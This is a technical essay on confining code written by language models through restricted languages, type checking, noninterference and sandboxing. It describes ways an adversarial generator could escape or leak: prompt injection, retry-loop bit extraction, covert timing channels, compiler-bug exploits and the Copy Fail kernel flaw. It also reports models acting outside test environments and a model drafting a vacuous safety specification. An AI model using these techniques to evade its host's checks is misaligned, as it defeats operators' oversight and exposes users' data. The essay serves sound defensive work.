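# Containing Untrusted Generated Code by Restricting the Language It Is Written In

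## What containing a program means

Containing a program means running it so that it can affect and reveal only what the person running it has allowed. The problem dates from the first computers that strangers shared. It has returned with language models, which write programs that other software often runs before anyone has read them. An operator can enforce the restriction through the machine, running the program as a separate process while the processor and operating system block its access to everything outside. The operator can also enforce it through the language, accepting only programs in a language where a forbidden action is either impossible to write or detectable before the program starts. Many designs combine the two.

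Suppose a company keeps its payroll in one file, with a name and a salary on each row. Someone in finance asks a language model for the total, the model writes a program, and the company's server runs it. The program must read every salary to compute the total, but it may reveal only the total. The model is the *generator*, a learned system that writes the program and that nobody has reason to trust. The *host* is the server together with the trusted script that starts the program and collects its answer.

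### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who calls a service, a program that belongs to someone else and that the customer needs but does not trust. He assumed that the system could already keep the service from accessing data the customer had not given it. The service could still compute the wrong answer or leak the customer's input to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson called the problem of preventing leaks the confinement problem.

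In the payroll example, the company is the customer and the program is the service, but here the owner receiving the data may be the model that wrote the program, because the answer usually goes back into the model's conversation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that requires a model to write its programs in a restricted form of the language Scala. In TACIT, the model's own conversation is one of the places that secret data must not reach.

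Lampson listed seven ways a service can leak data. A service with memory can hold the data until its owner next calls it. A service can also write the data to a file in its owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before the service finishes, send the owner a message, or encode the data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. The sixth leak works on systems that forbid opening a file for reading and writing at the same time, because any program there can test whether a file is in use. Two programs that are not allowed to exchange messages can then pass bits by opening and closing files. Lampson's procedure uses one file for the data and two more to keep sender and receiver in step. Seventh, a service can vary how much it computes between disk accesses while another program observes the changes in system speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message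 through as long as the effect is not zero.

He sorted the leaks into three categories:

- *Storage channels* are places that the operating system maintains and that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as files and file locks. In the payroll case, a copy of the records in a temporary folder would do.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The payroll program's legitimate channel is the total.
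- *Covert channels* are ways of passing information that nobody meant for communication. A payroll program that pauses one second for every thousand dollars of the director's salary uses its running time as one.

Lampson proposed rules for blocking the leaks on this list. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Total isolation*, in which a memoryless program calls no other program, is then sufficient to confine it. Lampson thought this impractical, because a request to the operating system is also a call, and even ordinary disk access can leak. He relaxed it to *transitivity*, which lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. He added two rules for the bill and the system load. *Masking* lets the customer determine everything that goes into those channels, and *enforcement* requires the operating system to make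 the program conform to the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing it down or adding spurious disk accesses. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept a limit on how much leaks instead.

Masking suits the payroll program poorly. Lampson's customer could calculate the bill from published prices, but a company that could calculate the payroll total another way would not need the program. The company can instead fix the form of the answer. If the host accepts only a single 32-bit integer, no run can leak more than 32 bits through that channel. But 32 bits are enough for one salary, and the host would accept the director's pay in place of the total. Memorylessness is also weaker here than in 1973. The host can start every program afresh, but the generator may still have earlier answers in its conversation when it writes the next program.

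Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a complete list to argue that an operating system could plausibly be made trustworthy. He was firmer that confinement has to work for an *arbitrary* program. It may stop an honest program from working, but it must not let any program leak information. He also insisted that confinement is a constraint on a program's execution, not an intrinsic property of the program. Restricting the language moves part of that constraint from the program's execution to its text.

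### From text to execution

The *target language* is the language the generator must deliver its program in. *Native code*, at one end of the range, consists of machine instructions that a processor executes directly, such as those that load a salary into a register and add it to a running sum. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that a host checks before running it. Haskell and Scala are typed source languages, in which every expression has a type, such as "integer" or "file", that limits what the program can do with it. In Lean, a program can come with a mathematical proof about its behaviour.

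After the program is delivered, a *checker* accepts or rejects it before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a Haskell system that shows this sequence in its simplest form. The host sends the model a request, a list of available functions and the type that the result must have, and the model sends back a program. If the program fits the type, an interpreter runs it. Otherwise, the model receives the error message and tries again. For example, if the required type is a plain integer and the model writes a program that deletes files and then returns a number, the checker rejects it. Haskell's types record whether a computation performs input or output, and a plain integer may not depend on a computation that does.

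Where speed matters, a compiler translates the accepted program into native code before it runs. W3C's *Overview* (2021) of the WebAssembly specification describes a more explicit path. The host decodes the binary file and validates it, which includes type-checking every function. It then instantiates the module, setting up its memory and supplying its imported functions, and only then calls one of its exported functions. An instruction that goes wrong causes a trap, which stops execution at once and reports the failure to the host.

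An operator can restrict the program at each of these steps, starting with the *interface*, which is set before the program exists. The interface is the set of functions and data that the host gives the generated program, and the results it accepts back. For the payroll, the host could provide one function that returns the next record and accept one integer as the result. Under WASI, the standard system interface for WebAssembly, a module has no access to the outside world except what the host grants, according to WASI's *Security* page. An ordinary Linux process, by contrast, inherits its user's broad permissions.

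One way to grant access is to hand over a *capability*, an unforgeable value that gives the program holding it both permission and the means to use a resource. The company's host would give the program a value standing for the payroll file. The program could not open the file by writing out its name, because a name is only text. In ELBA, such an attempt fails the type check because the reading function takes a capability, not a string. *LACUNA* (2026), a design in which a model fills marked gaps in an existing program, notes that code placed in a gap cannot use a capability that is not in scope there.

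The next opportunity comes when the program is translated. A compiler or a separate rewriting tool can insert checks, such as one before each memory access that the address lies within an allowed region. While the program runs, the operating system can refuse some of its requests. When the program finishes, the host can discard an answer of the wrong form.

Early and late restrictions differ in what they can detect. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper point out in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that a monitor sees one execution, whereas a program's text represents all its possible executions. This difference hardly matters for file access, since the monitor can stop a forbidden request when it comes, but it matters a great deal for secrets. Whether the payroll answer reveals Ann's salary depends on what the answer would have been if her salary had been different, and the monitor never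 sees that other run.

Run-time checks have the advantage for facts that emerge only during execution. ELBA's type checker cannot determine where a file path will lead after the operating system follows its links, so ELBA tests that at run time. With native code, most checks have to wait until then. Schneider and his co-authors tried to attach policies to machine instructions and found that such code does not explicitly mark even where one function calls another. Nor does it mark which number is a salary. A filter on operating-system requests can keep the payroll program off the network, but it cannot distinguish a total from a single person's pay.

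### What a guarantee covers

The most basic guarantee is *memory safety*, which means that the program reads and writes only memory that the host gave it. If the payroll has 500 records and the program asks for the 501st, a memory-safe run stops or reports an error, while an unsafe one may return whatever bytes come next, perhaps a password. Capabilities depend on memory safety, as Odersky and colleagues note, because a program that can write anywhere in memory can forge them. *Type soundness* is a theorem about a whole language, namely that a program accepted by the type system never performs an operation its types rule out. In a sound language, a program cannot use a salary, which is a number, as a capability to open a file.

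Neither guarantee concerns totals. For that the company needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must or must not do, such as "the result equals the sum of the salary column" or "the program never opens a network connection." *Noninterference* requires that changing the secret inputs does not change what an observer without clearance can see. If salaries are the secret, a program that counts the employees satisfies noninterference, because giving Ann a raise does not change the count. Her raise does change the total, so the program that computes it cannot satisfy the requirement. A useful specification for the payroll therefore has to permit the release of the total and forbid all other releases, which is harder to write than a flat prohibition.

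*Robust safety* means that a property holds for every confined program the checker accepts, including hostile ones. An example is the claim that no program that passes the checker can open a second file. Observing that one program opened only one file in tests does not establish this. Robust safety is close to Lampson's demand about arbitrary programs, except that the checker may reject some programs first.

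Lampson saw certifying the program as the only general remedy for a service that computes the wrong thing. A *certificate* is evidence, such as a proof, that comes with a program and that a checker can verify without trusting the program's author. The generator could deliver the payroll program with a proof that its result equals the sum of the column. Writing such proofs by hand has always taken a lot of work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a design built on Lean, relies on AI to remove much of that work. The model searches for a proof, and a reliable check that takes little compute rejects failed attempts. The checker can be small, and Schneider and colleagues mention one that took about six pages of C.

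The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In TACIT it is small, but it still includes the Scala compiler, the library that hands out capabilities, and the runtime that executes the accepted code. Suppose the company's host offers a function that should return payroll records but actually opens any file whose name it receives. An accepted program can then read the whole disk, even if the type checker is flawless.

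### Three kinds of generator

A generator may make mistakes. A program it writes to total the payroll might contain a leftover line that prints every record to a log, or might read last year's file. Such errors can do serious damage, but they are unrelated to the checker's weak points, and testing finds many of them.

A model may also be steered by instructions hidden in its input, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, someone might type into the notes field of a payroll record that any program processing the file should also send a copy to a certain address. A model that reads a few sample rows before writing its program may comply. TACIT does not stop the model from being influenced this way. It relies on the type check, which the resulting program must still pass, and on the program having no capability to send anything.

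An *adversarial generator* is one that the designer assumes will choose its programs to break the confinement. It might write a payroll program whose only purpose is to trigger a known compiler bug. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a reason to take this assumption seriously: both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their own models had acted outside test environments. Designers had allowed for hostile authors well before that. WebAssembly's *Security* page lists protecting users from "buggy or malicious modules" as a goal, and Odersky and colleagues treat the model behind the agent as a possible attacker throughout.

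If a guarantee is robust and all its premises hold, it applies no matter which of these generators wrote the program. If a premise fails, an adversarial generator is more likely to exploit the failure than a careless one. For example, a compiler bug that one program in a billion would trigger by accident is a minor risk with a careless generator, but a serious one with an adversarial generator that searches for it. An adversarial generator can also exploit the system's normal behavior. ELBA returns error messages so that the model can repair its program, but an attacker can use them to learn what the checker looks at. An attacker can also spread an attack over several runs, reading a secret in one and sending it out in another, if each step is permitted on its own.

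## Stating which effects must be bounded

A payroll program can stay inside its own memory and still send every employee's salary to a stranger. "Contained" therefore covers several separate requirements, and an operator has to decide which of them matter before choosing a language or a sandbox. Each entry in this list describes a payroll program that meets that entry's requirement but fails the next one.

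- *Memory safety*: a native payroll program might keep the address of its next routine in its own memory, overwrite that address with a salary by mistake, and jump there. It never wrote outside its memory, but execution lands in an arbitrary place.
- *Control-flow integrity*: execution follows only the paths laid down in the code, so that a call enters a function at its start and a return goes back to the caller. A program can respect this while calling the ordinary file-opening function on last year's payroll.
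- *Use of granted resources only*: the program touches no file, connection or other resource that the host has not handed to it. A program that uses nothing except the record-reading function and the integer result can still return the director's salary.
- *Noninterference*: a program that adds up the salaries and then loops forever, whatever the salaries are, reveals nothing and occupies the server until someone kills it.
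- *Bounded time and memory*: the program finishes within, say, ten seconds and 100 megabytes. A program that returns zero immediately does this easily.
- *Functional correctness*: the result is the one the specification calls for, here the sum of the salary column.

A program can meet a later requirement on the list and fail an earlier one. For example, it can copy the payroll to a temporary folder and still return the right total within a second. It can also send the word "hello" to an outside address, which reveals no salary but uses a network connection that nobody granted.

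In native code, a designer usually has to secure memory and control flow together before relying on any check inside the program. A jump into the middle of a routine can skip the test that guards a memory access, and a stray write can replace a return address.

The requirements also differ in whether and when the host can detect a violation. A program breaks a ten-second limit at a definite moment, and the host can stop it then. The host can never detect a violation of "the program eventually finishes" by watching the program run, because an endless program looks the same as a slow one at every point. Nor can it detect a breach of noninterference from a single run, as the earlier example of Ann's salary showed.

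### Type soundness as progress and preservation

Type soundness is often the first theorem proved about a typed language. *Well-Typed Languages are Sound* (2016) summarises it with Robin Milner's slogan that well-typed programs cannot go wrong, where going wrong means getting stuck at run time. The standard proof method, due to Wright and Felleisen, treats execution as a series of small steps. For example, `3000 + 4200` steps to `7200`, which is a value. A program that tries to add 3000 to a file is stuck, because it is not a value and no rule gives it a next step.

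Write $\vdash e : T$ for "the type system gives program $e$ the type $T$", and $e \to e'$ for "$e$ becomes $e'$ in one step". Soundness then follows from two lemmas:

- *Progress*: if $\vdash e : T$, then $e$ is a value or there is some $e'$ with $e \to e'$.
- *Preservation*: if $\vdash e : T$ and $e \to e'$, then $\vdash e' : T$.

Suppose the checker accepts a payroll program at type integer. Progress guarantees that the program has finished or can take a step. Preservation guarantees that what remains after the step still has type integer, so progress applies again, and no run reaches a stuck state.

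An endless loop passes this test, since it can always take another step. A deliberate abort can pass too. The progress lemma in *Oxide* (2019), a formal account of the systems language Rust, accepts an abort as well as a value or a further step. How much soundness helps with containment depends on what the language's rules count as stuck. If the only rule for reading a file requires a capability, soundness rules out reading without one. A language whose rules let any string open a file can also be sound, but its soundness does not restrict file access. Other guarantees need their own theorems. *Modeling Reachability Types with Logical Relations* (Bao, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proves termination and effect safety for a family of type systems whose soundness earlier work had established by progress and preservation.

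### Noninterference over pairs of runs

To define noninterference, the operator first specifies which inputs the observer must not be able to tell apart. Since the company releases only the total, two payrolls $x$ and $y$ are equivalent, written $x \sim y$, if they have the same names and the same total. For example, a payroll in which Ann earns 50,000 and the director 200,000 is equivalent to one in which Ann earns 120,000 and the director 130,000.

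Let $p(x)\downarrow$ mean that program $p$ finishes on input $x$, and let $\approx$ mean "looks the same to the observer". The *termination-insensitive* version of noninterference requires, for all $x$ and $y$:

$$x \sim y \;\wedge\; p(x)\downarrow \;\wedge\; p(y)\downarrow \;\Rightarrow\; p(x) \approx p(y)$$

A program that returns the total gives 250,000 on both payrolls and satisfies the formula. A program that returns the director's salary gives 200,000 and 130,000 and violates it. The *termination-sensitive* version adds a second condition, which *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) states as a separate criterion:

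$$x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; \big(p(x)\downarrow \;\Leftrightarrow\; p(y)\downarrow\big)$$

A program that loops forever if the director earns more than 150,000, and otherwise returns the total, hangs on the first payroll and finishes on the second. The termination-insensitive formula compares results only when both runs finish, so the program passes, although anyone who sees it hang learns something about the director's pay. The termination-sensitive version rejects the program because only one run finishes.

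Many checkers enforce only the weaker version because the stronger one would make them reject ordinary loops whose length depends on a secret. The usual defence is that whether a program terminates reveals at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues dispute this in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. If the observer sees output as it appears, a program can print one line for every thousand dollars of salary and then hang, which reveals the salary to the nearest thousand.

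*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines CaMeL, a published defence for agents that run model-written code, which repeated runs also defeat. CaMeL tracks secrets inside its interpreter, but the interpreter runs in an ordinary retry loop that the tracking does not cover. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last result can extract the entire secret one bit at a time. If the attacker halves the range of possible values on each run, twenty runs are enough to find any whole-dollar salary below about a million.

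Bay and Askarov's *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* accordingly reserves the weaker kind of condition for code that its users trust not to exploit termination aggressively. This excludes code from an adversarial generator. One solution is to admit only programs that always finish, since the two versions of the condition are then equivalent. A time limit on the host is not enough by itself, because users can see that a program was stopped after ten seconds, and that result may depend on a salary. The definition therefore has to count it as an output.

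For programs whose results are random, for instance because they call a model as they run, Garby and colleagues compare probability distributions over results. They prove that under the weaker version, the statistical distance between what the observer sees on two equivalent inputs is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If the program hangs on one run in a hundred with either input, the distance is at most 0.01. That is small for one run, but an attacker who chooses the program can make it hang as often as they need.

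### Robust safety

The formulas so far describe one program $p$. An operator who will run thousands of programs that do not exist yet needs a statement about all of them. Let $H[g]$ be the host running a generated program $g$ through its interface, and let a trace be the record of what happens in a run, such as which files it opened. If $\pi$ is the set of permitted traces, the host is robustly safe when:

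$$\forall g.\;\; \mathrm{accepted}(g) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{traces}(H[g]) \subseteq \pi$$

Noninterference can take the same quantifier over programs, but its conclusion must then concern pairs of traces.

*Robust Safety for Move* (Patrignani and Blackshear, 2021) shows why this is a stronger demand than sound types. Move is a language for programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain. The paper's example is a trusted module that issues coins and records the total supply, which should always equal the sum of all coins. The module passes Move's checks for type, memory and resource safety, and none of its own functions breaks the rule. But one function returns a writable reference to a coin's value, and a hostile caller that is itself well typed can use it to add 1,000 to that value without changing the recorded supply.

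The same mistake in the payroll interface would be a function that returns a writable reference to a record when the program only needs a copy. An accepted program could then raise Ann's salary. Patrignani and Blackshear proved that a module is robustly safe if a verifier establishes the module's rule in isolation and a further analysis finds no such leaked references. More than 99% of the real modules they examined passed that analysis, and the warnings about the rest were false alarms. They did not address confidentiality because all data on a blockchain is public.

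Proofs of this kind mostly concern the trusted code. *Cerise*, by Georges, Guéneau and colleagues, gives methods for proving a program correct on a processor with built-in capabilities, even when the program calls, or is called by, unknown and possibly malicious code. The host's side of an interface is a natural candidate for such a proof because it stays the same while the generated programs change.

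### Why skill and intent are not premises

A proof that every program the checker accepts has property $P$ applies to each accepted program, regardless of who wrote it, what the author wanted or how many attempts it took. The proof also covers accepted programs that only a more capable generator would think of.

Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for whole applications. They treat the model as an arbitrary computable function from prompts to programs. In the proof, they replace each call to the model with an ordinary function that obtains the program, type-checks it and runs it. The result is a well-typed program in the original language with the same visible effects, so the language's guarantees for ordinary programs hold for these applications too. Moon and Varshney also let the model return any value in their theorem about an agent framework.

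Skill still matters within the limits of $P$, such as in choosing which 32 bits to send back. It also matters whenever the theorem fails to describe the actual server, which can happen if any of four premises is false.

*The checker is sound.* The checker must accept only programs that the theorem covers. The generator can attack this premise directly, because it writes the checker's input. In standard Haskell, the function `unsafePerformIO` can give a computation that deletes files the type of a plain integer. Zhou and colleagues rely on a restricted subset, Safe Haskell, to exclude it. A generator that searches for flaws needs only one such function that Safe Haskell fails to exclude.

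*The model of the machine is faithful.* The theorem is about an idealised machine, but the program depends on a real compiler, runtime and processor. The idealised machine often leaves out running time, for example. In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (2014), Vanegue reviewed attacks on systems that require a safety proof with each program, and warned that any abstraction gives an attacker room for computation that the proof does not cover. The generator chooses the instructions, so it can look for a program that behaves differently on the real machine than on the idealised one.

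*The interface is complete.* Every effect must pass through functions that the theorem describes, and those functions must behave as described. Appel and Felten (2001) treated the second requirement as a separate proof task. The policy constrains the program, and the host must implement its side correctly. A generator cannot add functions to the interface, but it can call the existing ones in an order or with arguments that their author never considered, as the hostile caller did with the coins.

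*The specification is right.* $P$ must express what the operator wants. A generator that cannot edit $P$ can still exploit what $P$ omits. For example, a program that returns the sum and also opens a network connection satisfies "the result equals the sum". A generator that helps write the specification can make this premise false directly. In *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), language models drafted specifications for an agent framework. Although nobody had asked the model to cheat, in one configuration it left a field empty throughout, which made the safety condition on that field true of every run and therefore worthless. The draft passed all three of the paper's automatic quality checks.

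Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining assumption, that the specification matches the running software, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the size of the mismatch, which depends only on the software, but a more capable generator is more likely to find and use the mismatch.

### Proofs about one program, and tests

A proof can also cover a single program. It may establish more than a theorem about a whole language, for instance that a payroll program returns the correct sum, but it does not carry over to other programs. *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) points out that Iris-Wasm, a logic for reasoning about WebAssembly, requires its users to construct proofs for individual programs. An operator can restore the general guarantee by requiring a proof with every program and establishing once that the proof checker is sound.

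Testing gives much less assurance against a hostile author. If 3,000 independent test runs produce no failures, this supports a failure rate below about one in a thousand, provided later runs resemble the tests. A hostile author can break that condition. For example, a payroll program could return the correct total unless the salaries contain a particular 64-bit pattern, in which case it returns the director's pay. Testing a million random patterns would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of including the trigger. The author can then wait for a payroll with that pattern, or arrange for one.

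Tests of the generator have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues ran four models on the 105 attacks in the Slack portion of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in an agent's data. Every model resisted every attack, even with ELBA's information-flow policies switched off, so the test showed no benefit from the policies. The researchers then tested the worst case by making the parts of the agent that read hostile data carry out the attacker's instructions. Without the policies, the models resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks. With the policies on, the models resisted all 735, after the researchers reviewed and dismissed 29 false alarms in the scoring across the four models. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks completed under attack from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351.

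## Isolating native code

An operator can accept any machine code from the generator and enforce all restrictions from outside the program. The payroll program can then come from any compiler, use any library and run at close to full speed, because the host never analyzes what the code does. A restricted language is worth using only if it improves on this kind of isolation, so isolation's drawbacks and past failures matter.

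### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The processor already limits which memory an ordinary process can reach. The operating system gives each process a *page table*, which the processor uses to translate the program's addresses into physical memory. The payroll program's table has no entry for the host's memory, so the program cannot reach it. To do anything beyond computing, such as opening a file, the program has to make a *system call*, which transfers control to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system.

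A system-call filter limits what the program can ask the kernel to do. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a mode of the Linux filter seccomp that permits only reading, writing and exiting. A trusted launcher could open the payroll file and a channel for the answer, enter this mode and jump to the generated code. The program could then read the records and write a number, but it could not open another file or connect to anything. Most programs need more calls than that, and a seccomp filter that allows the file-opening call cannot limit it to one file name. The filter can check only the call's number and the raw values passed with it, and the file name is text stored elsewhere in memory.

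A *container* is a group of processes with a filter and a set of *namespaces*, which give the group its own view of files, processes and network connections. The container looks like a complete Linux machine from inside. In *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*, Agrawal (2026) uses containers for generated applications that must install packages and run a web server. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can reach endangers the others and the host.

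A *virtual machine* has its own kernel. A *hypervisor* runs beneath that kernel and maintains a second layer of page tables, which translates the addresses the guest kernel treats as physical into real physical addresses. Small virtual machines, such as those Firecracker runs, isolate short jobs this way. A program that takes over its guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which the guests share along with the processor and its caches.

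All these boundaries depend on large pieces of software, which Moon and Varshney point out have been audited but not formally verified. With processes and containers, the trusted base includes the whole kernel.

### Copy Fail

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that shows the consequences of this dependence. The flaw is a logic error in the kernel module through which ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption routines. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in a *page cache* shared by all processes on the machine. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that the flaw let any local user write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any file they could read.

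Changing four bytes in the page cache is enough to take over the machine. An attacker can alter the cached instructions of a system program that runs with administrator rights, such as `su`, and then run it. According to *CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, a post by the security company Mend, a 732-byte Python script did this on the first attempt, without being adapted to a particular kernel. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that look for altered files found nothing. Containers did not stop the attack, because the whole host shares the page cache.

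CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned that the flaw affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017. The kernel's developers had committed a fix on April 1, but no distribution had shipped it when the flaw was disclosed. One day after disclosure, UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) relayed reports of attacks.

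The flaw went unnoticed for more than eight years, until a researcher at the security firm Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. An adversarial generator that can search kernel code for such errors could also write a program that exploits one.

Exploiting the flaw requires calls that open the encryption interface and move file data into it, so the mode that permits only reading, writing and exiting would have stopped the exploit. DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail*, a trade blog post, claims that the filter most container operators rely on did not stop it. A filter therefore offers more protection when the program needs fewer calls. Those three calls are enough for a program that only adds up salaries, but not for one that installs packages and starts a server. In a virtual machine, the exploit by itself would have given the program control of its own guest, not of the host.

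### Software fault isolation

Another approach denies the program direct access to the kernel. In *software fault isolation*, the generated code runs inside the host's process, and a checker rejects any code that contains a system-call instruction. The program sends its requests to a trusted *runtime* in the same process, and the runtime decides whether to pass them to the kernel. Yee and colleagues wanted this barrier between program and kernel because they assumed operating systems have defects.

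The program now shares a page table with the host, so something else has to keep it out of the host's memory. In 1993, Wahbe, Lucco, Anderson and Graham published a solution that gives the untrusted code a fixed region of memory and, before each memory access, inserts instructions that force the address into that region.

Suppose the region is 4 GiB long, which is $2^{32}$ bytes, and starts at the hexadecimal address `0x2_0000_0000`. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the last eight digits give a position within the region and the digits before them identify the region itself. If the payroll program tries to write to `0x7_1234_5678`, the inserted code keeps the last eight digits and replaces the rest with those of the base:

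$$\mathtt{0x2\_0000\_0000} + (\mathtt{0x7\_1234\_5678} \bmod 2^{32}) = \mathtt{0x2\_1234\_5678}$$

This is *address masking*. It leaves an address inside the region unchanged and converts any other address to one inside it. The write still happens, so if the program keeps Ann's salary at `0x2_1234_5678`, the salary is overwritten without an error message, and the total may be wrong even though the host is safe.

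A hostile program could try to skip the masking by jumping straight to the write. Wahbe and his co-authors prevented this with *reserved registers*. A register is a small storage slot in the processor. The program may access memory only through a reserved register, and may change that register only with the masking instructions. If a jump skips the masking, the register still holds an older address, which is also inside the region. Jumps to computed destinations go through a reserved register too.

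### Native Client and aligned jumps

The 1993 method assumed that a program's bytes can be read as instructions in only one way, which is true on processors whose instructions all have the same length. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, McCamant and Morrisett set out to extend fault isolation to x86 PC processors, where instructions vary in length and the meaning of a byte depends on where the processor starts reading.

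For example, the five bytes `B8 CD 80 00 00` load the number 32,973 into a register. If the program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads `CD 80`, which is a Linux system call. A checker that reads the code from the beginning finds the load but not the system call.

Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted machine code in a web browser, restricts computed jumps by aligning their targets. It divides the code into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross a block boundary. Before a jump to a computed address, the program must clear the last five bits of that address, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32. A jump to `0x12345` lands on `0x12340`, the start of a block. The checker treats the rounding and the jump as one unit, so other jumps cannot land between them.

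Yee and colleagues prove that the program can reach only instructions that the checker has read. Suppose it is executing one of those instructions. There are three ways to get to another:

- The program can continue to the next instruction, which the checker has also read.
- It can jump to an address written in the code, and the checker has confirmed that an approved instruction starts there.
- It can jump to a computed address. The rounding sends it to the start of a block, where an instruction always begins because none crosses the boundary.

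The rules also exclude the usual return instruction, which takes its destination from memory, because another thread could change the destination between the check and the return. To restrict reads and writes, the 2009 version used memory segments, an older x86 feature that lets the processor limit accesses to one range, so the checker only had to ensure that the program did not change the segment settings.

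### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, returned to the reserved registers of 1993 on ARM64, the processor family in Apple's computers and many cloud servers. All ARM64 instructions are four bytes long, so the program has no hidden instructions to find and needs no padding to align them. The system, LFI for short, converts an unsafe load from the address in register `x1` into two instructions:

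```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw
ldr x0, [x18]
```

Register `x21` always holds the base of the region, and `w1` is the lower half of `x1`. The first instruction does the masking described above in one step, by adding the two and putting the result in the reserved register `x18`. The second instruction loads the data. For the simplest loads and stores, ARM64 can do the masking within the memory instruction, with no added overhead.

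A load can also add a fixed offset of up to 32 KiB to a masked address, which might carry it past the edge of the region. LFI therefore leaves 48 KiB of unusable addresses at each end, where any access stops the program.

An LFI program may jump to any instruction in its own code, including the middle of a routine. This is harmless to the host because the reserved registers make each instruction safe regardless of what ran before it. The jumps can still disrupt the program's own logic, including by skipping a security check, so a check inside the generated code can't be relied on to constrain that code.

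LFI has since become part of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. LLVM's documentation describes support for ARM64, plans for x86, and a faster setting that masks writes but not reads. Yedidia measured a slowdown of about 1% for the equivalent setting. This setting may suit an operator who fears only accidental damage, but a payroll program running under it could read passwords from the host's memory.

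### The verifier

The compiler that inserts the masking need not be trustworthy, because a *verifier* checks the finished machine code before it runs. The generator can even write the machine instructions itself. LFI's verifier goes through the code once and enforces three rules. Memory accesses and computed jumps must use reserved registers or addressing modes that are always safe. Only the approved masking instructions may change reserved registers. Every instruction must be on an allowlist that excludes system calls.

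The core of this verifier is 300 lines of Rust, though it relies on a larger disassembler, which turns bytes into instructions. The verifier checks about 34 MB of code per second on a MacBook Air. Running LLVM's output unchecked means trusting all of LLVM, which has over two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that cause it to translate programs incorrectly.

Even a small verifier can be wrong. Native Client's verifier had fewer than 600 C statements, but Google's own tests with random instructions exposed critical defects, and a public contest found exploitable bugs in early versions. Some test programs also made the processor hang until someone switched the machine off and on, which led Google to restrict the permitted instructions further.

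*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presented a replacement for Google's checker, with a machine-checked proof. RockSalt matches the code against three patterns and rejects everything else: harmless instructions, jumps to a fixed address, and the rounding-and-jump pair. The checker takes about 80 lines in the proof assistant Coq, which the researchers translated by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C plus generated tables. On a binary compiled from about 200,000 lines of C, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90 seconds, both on a 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon.

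The theorem covers every program that RockSalt accepts. If the host loads the program with its code and data in separate segments, the program reads and writes only its data segments, leaves its code unchanged, executes no forbidden instruction, and transfers control only within its code or to the runtime's entry points. The proof shows that each accepted instruction preserves these conditions, except in the rounding-and-jump pair, which restores them only after both instructions have run. This guarantee is robust safety, as defined earlier, for the property of staying inside the sandbox.

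The 10,000-line Coq proof concerns a model of the processor, which the researchers tested against real processors on more than 10 million executed instructions. Those tests missed one wrong bit in a rarely used instruction, which the researchers found only when they tried to prove that every byte sequence has a single reading. The model also omits floating-point instructions, interrupts and concurrency, although Native Client allowed programs to use several threads. The proof covers the Coq version of the checker, but the researchers expected operators to run the C translation, so part of the trusted base is still ordinary C. They tested that translation against Google's checker on over two thousand small programs.

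### What native isolation costs

Software fault isolation slows the computation itself. These are slowdowns relative to unconfined native code on the SPEC suites, standard collections of demanding programs:

| System | Processor | Benchmark | Average slowdown | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client (Yee and colleagues) | x86, model not stated | SPEC2000 | under 5% | 13% |
| LFI (Yedidia) | Apple M1, 3.2 GHz | 14 programs from SPEC 2017 | 6.4% | 17% |
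| LFI (Yedidia) | Google Cloud T2A, 3.0 GHz | same 14 programs | 7.3% | not stated |

The 1993 system's slowdown averaged about 20% on an older version of the suite. Native Client's slowdown came mainly from alignment. The alignment padding enlarged one program by 57.5%, and larger code uses the processor's instruction cache less efficiently.

Processes and containers barely slow the computation, but they add a delay each time the program crosses the boundary. On the Google Cloud machine, Yedidia timed a request that does no work. It took 26 nanoseconds in LFI and 160 in an ordinary Linux process. In gVisor, a container system that uses separate processes to handle a program's system calls, it took 12,019.

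Which method is faster depends on how often the program makes calls outside its sandbox. LFI's 7.3% slowdown adds 73 milliseconds per second of computing, but each call takes 134 nanoseconds less than in an ordinary process, so LFI breaks even at about 545,000 calls per second. Compared with gVisor, it breaks even at about 6,100. A payroll program that fetches 500 records and adds them up is so short that neither difference matters.

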